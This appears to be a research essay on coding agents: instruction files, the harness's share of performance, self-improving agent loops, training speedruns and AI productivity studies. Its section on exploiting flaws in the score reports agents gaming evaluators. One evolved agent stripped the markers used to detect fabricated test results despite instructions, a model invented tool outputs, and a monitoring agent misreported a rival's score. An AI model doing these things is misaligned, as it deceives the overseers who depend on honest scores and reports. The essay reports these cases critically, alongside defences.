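Other instruction files go stale because nobody updates them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files had never changed since someone added them. To see what agents do with an outdated file, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed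 out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed.

Xu and Wu suggest that this happens because makers train models to rank instructions above anything they read while using a tool, which protects agents from malicious text hidden in files and web pages. The instruction file counts as an instruction, but the agent reads the code through a tool. Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence could lead an agent to follow an outdated convention if a developer has just adopted a new one and hasn't yet updated the code, a case the experiment didn't include.

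Tooling therefore needs upkeep, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tracked in a repository for six weeks. Of the 118 recorded agent failures, 48 were documents that no longer matched the files they described. Each new check stopped one form of this mismatch, but another appeared within one to nine days. Some fixes caused new problems, such as a background program that kept synchronising files while agents were editing them. The rules and skills grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in eighteen days. A clean-up two days later cut them by about a third, but they immediately began to grow again. The most common errors didn't run out, because every change to the repository could create new ones, and much of the later work on tools went into keeping up with those changes.

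New models add another kind of waste, because they may no longer need some of the written rules. In the replays, Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of five tasks on which an agent had once failed, and in three of the four it didn't repeat the failure, with or without the fix. Only one of those three tested whether a written rule was still necessary, and the original failures had happened on other models, so this is only a hint that some lessons had expired. The failure that did return concerned outdated numbers in documents. A better model may stop making rash decisions by itself, but it can still overlook a number in a file it had no reason to open. Checking for expired rules is cheap, as all thirty runs together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

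### How much comes from the harness and how much from the model

If harnesses contributed most of an agent's ability, developers could improve agents substantially without changing the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects evidence that harnesses contribute a lot. On one leaderboard, the same model's score differed by up to nearly 48 points between harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked tasks, the differences reached 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These gaps are far larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance in models.

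Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) suspected that some of these differences were chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then reran the same combinations. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same combination changed just as many. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although Claude Code is a commercial product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Changing the model mattered far more. In Claude Code, the weakest of the seven models solved 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks, and the strongest solved 36 or 37.

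Liu and Han did find large harness effects for particular models. The harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit a length limit. With another model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. They also describe an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Fixing a faulty harness can therefore bring a large one-time gain, but there seems to be much less to gain from improving a harness that already works properly.

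A study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues provides the most direct evidence about repeated improvement. Over 35 successive releases of one harness, scores with a fixed model didn't rise significantly, while the amount of text the model had to process nearly doubled. Some releases were probably meant to add features rather than raise scores. Still, this is what one would expect if developers working with a fixed model soon have few tooling improvements left to make.

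Broader comparisons also find that the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, estimates that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. The top-scoring harness, OpenClaw, led by a hundredth of a point and is maintained by several of the researchers.

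These ranges depend on which models a study includes. The three best models in ShellBench scored within 1.1 points of each other, but the top one, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 65.3% in another harness, Pi. A developer who already uses one of the best models might therefore gain more from changing harnesses than from switching to a competitor's model of the same generation.

All of these studies compare general-purpose harnesses, which contain nothing about the developer's own project. SkillsBench kept the model and harness fixed and added knowledge, and the gains were sometimes large enough to make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with skills passed 34.9% of tasks, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 without them. Developers can probably improve their tooling most by adding this kind of knowledge, but the number of useful facts about one project is also limited.

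### When another round of tooling pays

A calculation shows how tools can speed up the building of more tools while progress still slows. Suppose the developer spends 20 hours of her 40-hour week on work her tools can speed up, and the other 20 talking to customers and deciding what to build. Each round of tooling cuts whatever time the first kind of work still takes by 10%. The first round takes her 4 hours. She spends 2 of them working with the agent, which the tools speed up as much as her other work with it, and 2 working out what to improve, which they don't speed up.

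Round n then saves 2 × 0.9^(n−1) hours a week and costs 2 + 2 × 0.9^(n−1) hours. Dividing the cost by the saving gives the number of weeks until the round has paid for itself:

payback = 1 + 1/0.9^(n−1)

The last column of the table shows how long her original week's work takes after each round.

| Round | Cost (hours) | Saving (hours a week) | Payback (weeks) | Time for the same work (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
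| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 38.0 |
| 5 | 3.31 | 1.31 | 2.5 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 2.27 | 0.27 | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 2.09 | 0.09 | 22.2 | 20.8 |

The tools make better tools faster to build, since round 20 takes little more than half as many hours as round 1. But the time each round saves falls much faster than the time it takes. The first ten rounds take 33 hours and save 13 hours a week, while the next ten take 25 hours and save 4.5 hours a week.

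If the tools sped up all 4 hours of a round instead of half, every round would take two weeks to save the time spent on it. That period would stay the same only because the time spent on each round and the time it saved would shrink together. Her work would still take more than 20 hours, so by Amdahl's law she could never quite double her output.

Upkeep makes later rounds less worthwhile. If the tools from each round need fifteen minutes of attention a week, round 1 still recovers the time spent on it in 2.3 weeks. Round 20 saves 16 minutes a week, or about one minute after upkeep, and takes more than two years to recover the time spent on it. She should stop well before round 20, even though her agent still makes mistakes that a new rule could prevent.

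Suppose a better model arrives after round 10, and her tools can reach 30 of the original 40 hours instead of 20. The next round can then work on 17 hours, made up of the 7 that remain of the old 20 and the 10 new ones. It saves 1.7 hours a week instead of 0.7, and recovers the time spent on it in 1.6 weeks instead of 3.9. The recovery time then lengthens again, reaching 3.5 weeks in round 20, compared with 8.4 under the old model. The upper limit on her output rises from twice the original level to four times.

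The calculation also assumes that her old tools stay useful. If a new model made them unnecessary six weeks after she built them, a tool from round 5 would already have saved twice the time it took to build, but one from round 20 would have saved less time than it took. Tools that supply facts about her project are more likely to stay useful than workarounds for a model's recurring mistakes, because the next model won't have those facts either.

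## Agents that rewrite their own tools

Several systems now run the tooling loop without a developer. They record every attempt and its score, which shows how gains change over successive rounds more clearly than developers' impressions do.

### How the search works

Nearly all of these systems use the same algorithm. Someone supplies a program and a test that scores it. The system picks a version of the program, and a language model reads it along with earlier results and proposes a change. The system tests the changed program, stores it if it scores well, and continues from one of the stored versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, where the model's changes are the mutations and the test scores determine which ones survive.

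The simplest systems continue only from the best version so far. They can get stuck, because a change that lowers the score may be the first half of a larger improvement. If an agent gets a new search tool but its prompt doesn't yet explain how to use it, its score may fall until another change fixes the prompt. Many systems therefore keep mediocre versions too, and sometimes go back to them.

The search feeds back on itself when the program being edited affects the agent that edits it. An agent that improves a training script doesn't get better at making edits unless someone uses that script to train the agent's own model. When an agent edits its own harness, each retained edit changes the agent that makes the next one.

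### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They began with a deliberately simple coding agent that used the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files.

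Each round began by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second model read the record of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement, which the parent then made to its own code. The resulting child attempted ten tasks to test whether it could still edit code. About half of the children could. These joined the archive whatever their score and attempted 50 more tasks, and the most promising attempted another 140.

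An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If it solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be selected.

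After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the first agent. It could view part of a file and replace a single passage, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. Along the way, the score fell below the parent's in rounds 4 and 56 before rising again. The archive allowed the search to continue through these dips. When Zhang and colleagues always edited the latest agent instead, the score reached only 23%, and when they always edited the best one, it reached 39.7%. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) had reported a similar rise a month earlier, from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the same benchmark.

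Much of this gain was possible because the first agent was poor. OpenHands, a harness designed by people, solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and about $22,000 to catch up with existing human work. That is impressive for a system that ran without human help, but it is also the kind of large, one-time gain that Liu and Han found from fixing a faulty harness.

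The scores used to guide the search also somewhat overstated its progress, since selecting the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky results. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

The improvements transferred unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini barely helped two Claude models on that benchmark, raising one from 32.0% to 33.3% and the other from 35.6% to 36.8%. Perhaps its new tools mostly corrected mistakes that those models didn't make.

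Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the initial agent.

### Eight days of search against two years of human work

The company Weco AI applied the same idea to agents that do AI research. In its system, AIDE², an inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's harness. Each task has a fixed dollar budget. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the average score goes up. The models stay the same.

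*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which the system kept seven of 99 rewrites and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The budgets were fixed, so these gains can't come from spending more on each task. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such limit, and its better agents cost more to run than its first one. One of AIDE²'s improvements was to give the agent a short summary of its history at every step instead of the entire history. On two benchmarks this made prompts about fifty times shorter, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

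Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that they had not used in the search. Higher scores are better in every row, but the scales differ.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from attempt 47 | Agent from attempt 85 | Weco's commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (training models) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
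| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasts) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the commercial one on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences were within the margin of error. The weather result comes from three runs on a single task, and the commercial agent's results varied widely between runs, so the apparently large difference is uncertain.

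So eight days of search roughly matched or beat two years of human work, but the search built on earlier human work. The outer agent, which wrote the rewrites, was Weco's commercial agent, so it already benefited from those two years. The inner agent began as a simplified version of AIDE, which people had also designed. The commercial agent did no better on ALE-Bench than the starting agent, which suggests that its developers hadn't tuned it for that kind of puzzle.

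Most of the gains came early. The system kept five of its first 47 rewrites but only two of the next 52. Between attempts 47 and 85, the ALE-Bench score rose by 77 points, compared with 177 before that, and the other three scores hardly changed. The system kept only two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

### Whether a better improver improves faster

A loop can produce all of these gains and still fade if its agents don't also get better at improving agents.

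Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made every edit. Its gains soon levelled off, and it reached 39% on SWE-bench and 28% on Polyglot, compared with 50% and 38% for the standard version. Only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when evolved agents made the edits. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been better at modifying agents.

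Self-improvement didn't make progress cheaper, though. The version with the fixed improver cost about $10,000 and gained 1.9 points per $1,000, while the self-improving version gained 1.4 points per $1,000. The self-improving version's extra $12,000 bought 11 more points, or 0.9 per $1,000. Spending that money on the fixed version might have bought even less, since that version had stalled, but the experiment didn't test this.

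The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at a 2026 conference, identifies a mismatch between coding scores and the ability to self-improve. An agent may be good at fixing bugs in web software but bad at redesigning agents. The paper's system therefore judges an agent by the scores of all its descendants, or its clade, a term used by the biologist Julian Huxley. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, Live-SWE-agent, changes its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds.

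Srikanth and colleagues ran the most direct test, which they call an ignition test. They took the inner agent from attempt 47 and had two outer agents improve it, one being that same evolved agent and the other Weco's commercial agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers consider the test inconclusive.

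Both averages ended strikingly close to the original run's 0.778. The model, budget and tasks may not allow much higher scores. If so, a better improver would reach the limit sooner but not exceed it. Harder tasks might give a faster improver more room to show an advantage.

### When agents speed up training

In March 2026 Karpathy had a coding agent improve the code that trains nanochat, a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. The agent made a change, trained the model for up to five minutes, and kept the change if the model's prediction error fell. It ran by itself for two days and, according to Fortune (2026), found 20 improvements in 700 experiments.

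The agent had made its changes on a 12-layer model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) relays Karpathy's report that the changes also worked on a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. This is good evidence that the gains weren't just luck. The nanochat leaderboard's rules require changes to work on models of different depths. The leaderboard's baseline at the end of January was 3.04 hours, so earlier improvements had already cut the time by a third.

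In a chart from Karpathy's project, which Garry's List reproduces, most of the improvements adjust a setting, such as how much data the model processes before each update. The chart shows 15 kept changes in 83 experiments, or about one in six, compared with about one in 35 over the two-day run. The lower rate in the two-day run would fit with easy improvements running out, though the two figures may come from different starting points.

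None of this improved Karpathy's agent, because nanochat's training code had no effect on the agent's own model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did improve the training of the models it runs on. It evolves code with a standard evolutionary algorithm, using a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

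By Amdahl's law, these two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it entirely would shorten training by only about 5%. Every later Gemini model can benefit from the faster kernel, but training won't get shorter again until AlphaEvolve finds another improvement. It would take 69 separate savings of 1% to halve the training time.

The saving also does very little to help AlphaEvolve make its next discovery. If Google spent all of it on more AlphaEvolve searches, the gain would be small next to the computing it already has. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. That is worth a great deal of money to a company of Google's size, but it too would do little to speed up further discoveries.

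These improvements can still add up if the system keeps finding them. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, while earlier work had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether such savings are coming faster than before.

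### The contest to train a small GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a longer history of how such savings accumulate. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest to reach a set prediction error holds the record. The table shows how the record time fell, with approximate dates.

| Period | Record at start and end | Months to halve the time at that pace |
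|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 3 min | 2 |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 min throughout | no clear progress |
| July to October 2025 | 3 min to 2 min 20 s | 8 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 min 20 s to 1 min 26 s | 7 |
| March to June 2026 | 1 min 26 s to 1 min 17 s | 20 |

METR (2026) classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants were mostly catching up with published research at first, which goes quickly, but increasingly had to do research themselves.

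The 2025 pause in the NanoGPT speedrun is a reason to be cautious about declaring a feedback loop finished. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen optimizations that contestants had already applied by then, and a commenter on it recalls the impression that the contest had saturated. The record has since fallen by more than half.

AI agents are credited on four of the 77 records, each time alongside a person. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records look similar and that nobody knows how much computing or human guidance the agents needed. One agent noticed that the code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

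In June 2026 an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, according to a researcher's post on Backlist. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* lists less precise arithmetic among the main techniques. This arithmetic is faster, but the model has to be able to tolerate the rounding errors.

A variant of the contest counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. The optimizer adjusts the model's numbers during training. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the company let Claude Code and Codex work on this variant for two weeks, during which they ran about 10,000 experiments and used about 14,000 hours of chip time. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

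The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they made no progress when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. After the company dropped that rule, the agents got down to 3,037 steps. People then overtook them, and the agents' final record builds on methods that other contestants had published. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work. In the first run, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it kept concluding that it had finished.

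Agents may still come to dominate contests like this without inventing much. In Parameter Golf, a related contest, Weco's agent Aiden set seven records in about 22 days, while the most successful person set three. According to the AI Engineer (2026) conference page, Aiden reads public papers and other contestants' code as well as its own results. This resembles the community of small contributors that Hanson thought a good tool needs, except that one contributor is an agent that can try far more combinations than a person.

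### Exploiting flaws in the score

A search that runs thousands of experiments will also find ways to raise the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the search keeps a version that does this, later versions inherit the flaw. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyses thousands of attempts by three leading models, treats reward hacking as one of the main ways self-improving systems fail.

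Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a test result instead of running the test. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool it hadn't used.

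One evolved agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers the detector used to find invented results, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer find them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting the invented results from the model's output. Selecting agents by score alone would have favored the one that cheated.

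Recursive had a similar problem. According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), the company admitted that its system kept trying to game its evaluator, so making the evaluator harder to game became part of the loop.

One defence against cheating is to hide the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see it, although the agent that removed the markers did so without being able to see it. Another defence is to score the agent's work and its rewrites separately. In AIDE², the inner agent sees one score while it works, but the system chooses which rewrites to keep based on results from data the agent never sees. A search that compares 99 rewrites on the same hidden data can still pick one that fits that data by chance, which is why the four outside benchmarks matter.

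More realistic tests help too. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up kernels, then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speedups held. The starting agent's kernels failed this check in 55% of cases and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's commercial agent. The search was not designed to reduce this failure rate. A reminder in the final agent's prompts that a hidden test will decide the score may have helped, but the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

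The final agent also repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever a single one failed. The repair was useful, but an agent that can repair its test could also weaken it, so a person should read such changes before accepting them. Some of the agent's other additions did nothing. One rule, meant to avoid picking a lucky result, never changed which solution the agent chose in the outside tests. Automated searches can apparently accumulate useless additions, as instruction files do.

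Contest organizers ask for repeated runs because a contestant could otherwise retrain the same model with different random seeds until one run happened to beat the record. Before submitting anything, Aiden checks that the gain is larger than the noise and was achieved within the rules. Other people then review and reproduce the result.

Humans still need to check results when one agent watches another. Prime Intellect had a Claude agent report on both competitors, and the agent credited Codex with 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. The Claude agent had counted only the results Codex had formally saved, although nobody had told it to, and it had included unsaved results elsewhere in the same report.

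Careful checking makes each round more expensive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 and produced a single noisy score. Srikanth and colleagues left their ignition test undecided because it would have cost too much to do more runs and give the agent from each one a full outside evaluation.

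## How much more developers and researchers get done with AI

AI has raised developers' output enormously at the start of the development process and far less at the end. Researchers count what each stage produces because a developer's work has no single score like the one an agent gets after each attempt at editing a training script. Developers save related edits together as a commit, then submit commits as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change and merge it into the project. Occasionally, the team publishes the project as a release.

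### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and submit a finished pull request. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the gains together and gives the total as a multiple of output before adoption.

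| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The 180% is an average of each developer's percentage gain, and people who rarely commit gained the most. For the most active quarter of developers, the three gains in commits were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to about 90%. Some of the effect may come from timing, since people often adopt a new tool when they start a big piece of work. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

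To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. From the autocomplete figures, they estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At 0.25, extra code adds little to releases unless people also put more effort into reviewing, combining and releasing it. In the model, a tool that only wrote code would raise releases by just 9% even if it wrote infinitely fast, which is about what autocomplete already achieves. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law with several bottlenecks in a row. Supervised agents exceeded it because they also help with commits and pull requests. A developer building tools for her agent would therefore probably gain more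 from one that helps with review than from one that helps it write faster.

Releasing more software creates value only if people use it. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents spread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found no rise in how much people used each month's new apps during their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be bad, or people may have limited time to find and try new ones. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have added more value.

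Companies could speed up the late stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to form smaller teams and move people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

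Other things changed at the company over the same months, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each AI user with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the usual level, but the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

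The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this is a crude measure because code can be hard to maintain for years without anyone undoing it. The company put no limit on spending, which made it an unusually good place for AI to succeed. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

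The strain appeared in code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents likewise reported having more pull requests to review and seeing newcomers submit low-effort, AI-written changes.

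Developers at the company gained more the longer they used AI. Output rose about 12% immediately after adoption and reached twice its old level after nine months of use. The growth could have come from people steadily building better instruction files and skills, or learning to use agents well. But new models arrived during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

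Demirer and colleagues have better evidence, from developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These developers' gains fell from an initial peak, held steady under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and rose sharply only after Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when its model didn't change, showed no growing gain. If a tooling feedback loop were compounding, output should have kept rising between model releases. This suggests that new models contributed most of the growth, although better tooling may have improved quality in ways that commit counts would miss.

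### Passing tests and passing review

Many of the experiments on harnesses and instruction files counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests. METR (2026) checked how well passing tests predicts whether a project would accept the code. Four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

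Maintainers can be inconsistent or picky, so METR also gave them changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

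The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, so although pass rates overstate how useful agents are, they may also fail to reflect some of the value of a good instruction file.

### Trials with and without AI

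A randomised trial can show, at least in principle, whether developers would have done the same work without AI, which output counts cannot. From February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then allowed AI on a random selection of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

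That result is now out of date because it concerns models from before most developers used agents. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR 2026). AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the real gains were probably larger than it measured, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a trial that took it away for half of their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

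Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI shortens eight of them by 5% and two by 80%, so it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. Nobody knows how large this bias was in practice. Another problem was that developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

### Speed and value in workers' own estimates

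Because trials had become harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three other questions asked about the value of their work, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI.

A speedup from AI can overstate the value added, because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works forty hours a week and spends four of them having an agent build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. AI doesn't help with her other work. Without AI, the same work would take 156 hours, so she could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks building that website by hand, and it may have added very little to her research.

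Even the answers about value could be too high. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views about AI.

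The estimates still contain some information. Most respondents answered different questions roughly consistently, and the median estimate of how much AI had raised the value of their work grew from 1.3-fold in March 2025 to twofold a year later. A constant bias would inflate both figures but would not create the rise between them.

### What eight times as much code implies

Productivity at AI companies matters most for the research loop. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged.

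Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this represents. Kwa's measure is the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up, in all activities and without AI, to be equally productive. It therefore counts value and not code. The simplest version of the argument starts from a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If researchers produce M times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output is multiplied by M^β, where β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked. If M is 8, research output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

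The uplift depends heavily on β. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if they spent a quarter, it would be 1.68. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

One might expect the answer to depend just as much on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The formula above assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. For other values, Kwa uses

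U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

where U is the uplift and g is how many times as much code a researcher writes in an hour of coding. With M fixed at 8, these give the following results.

| σ | Code per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
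| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

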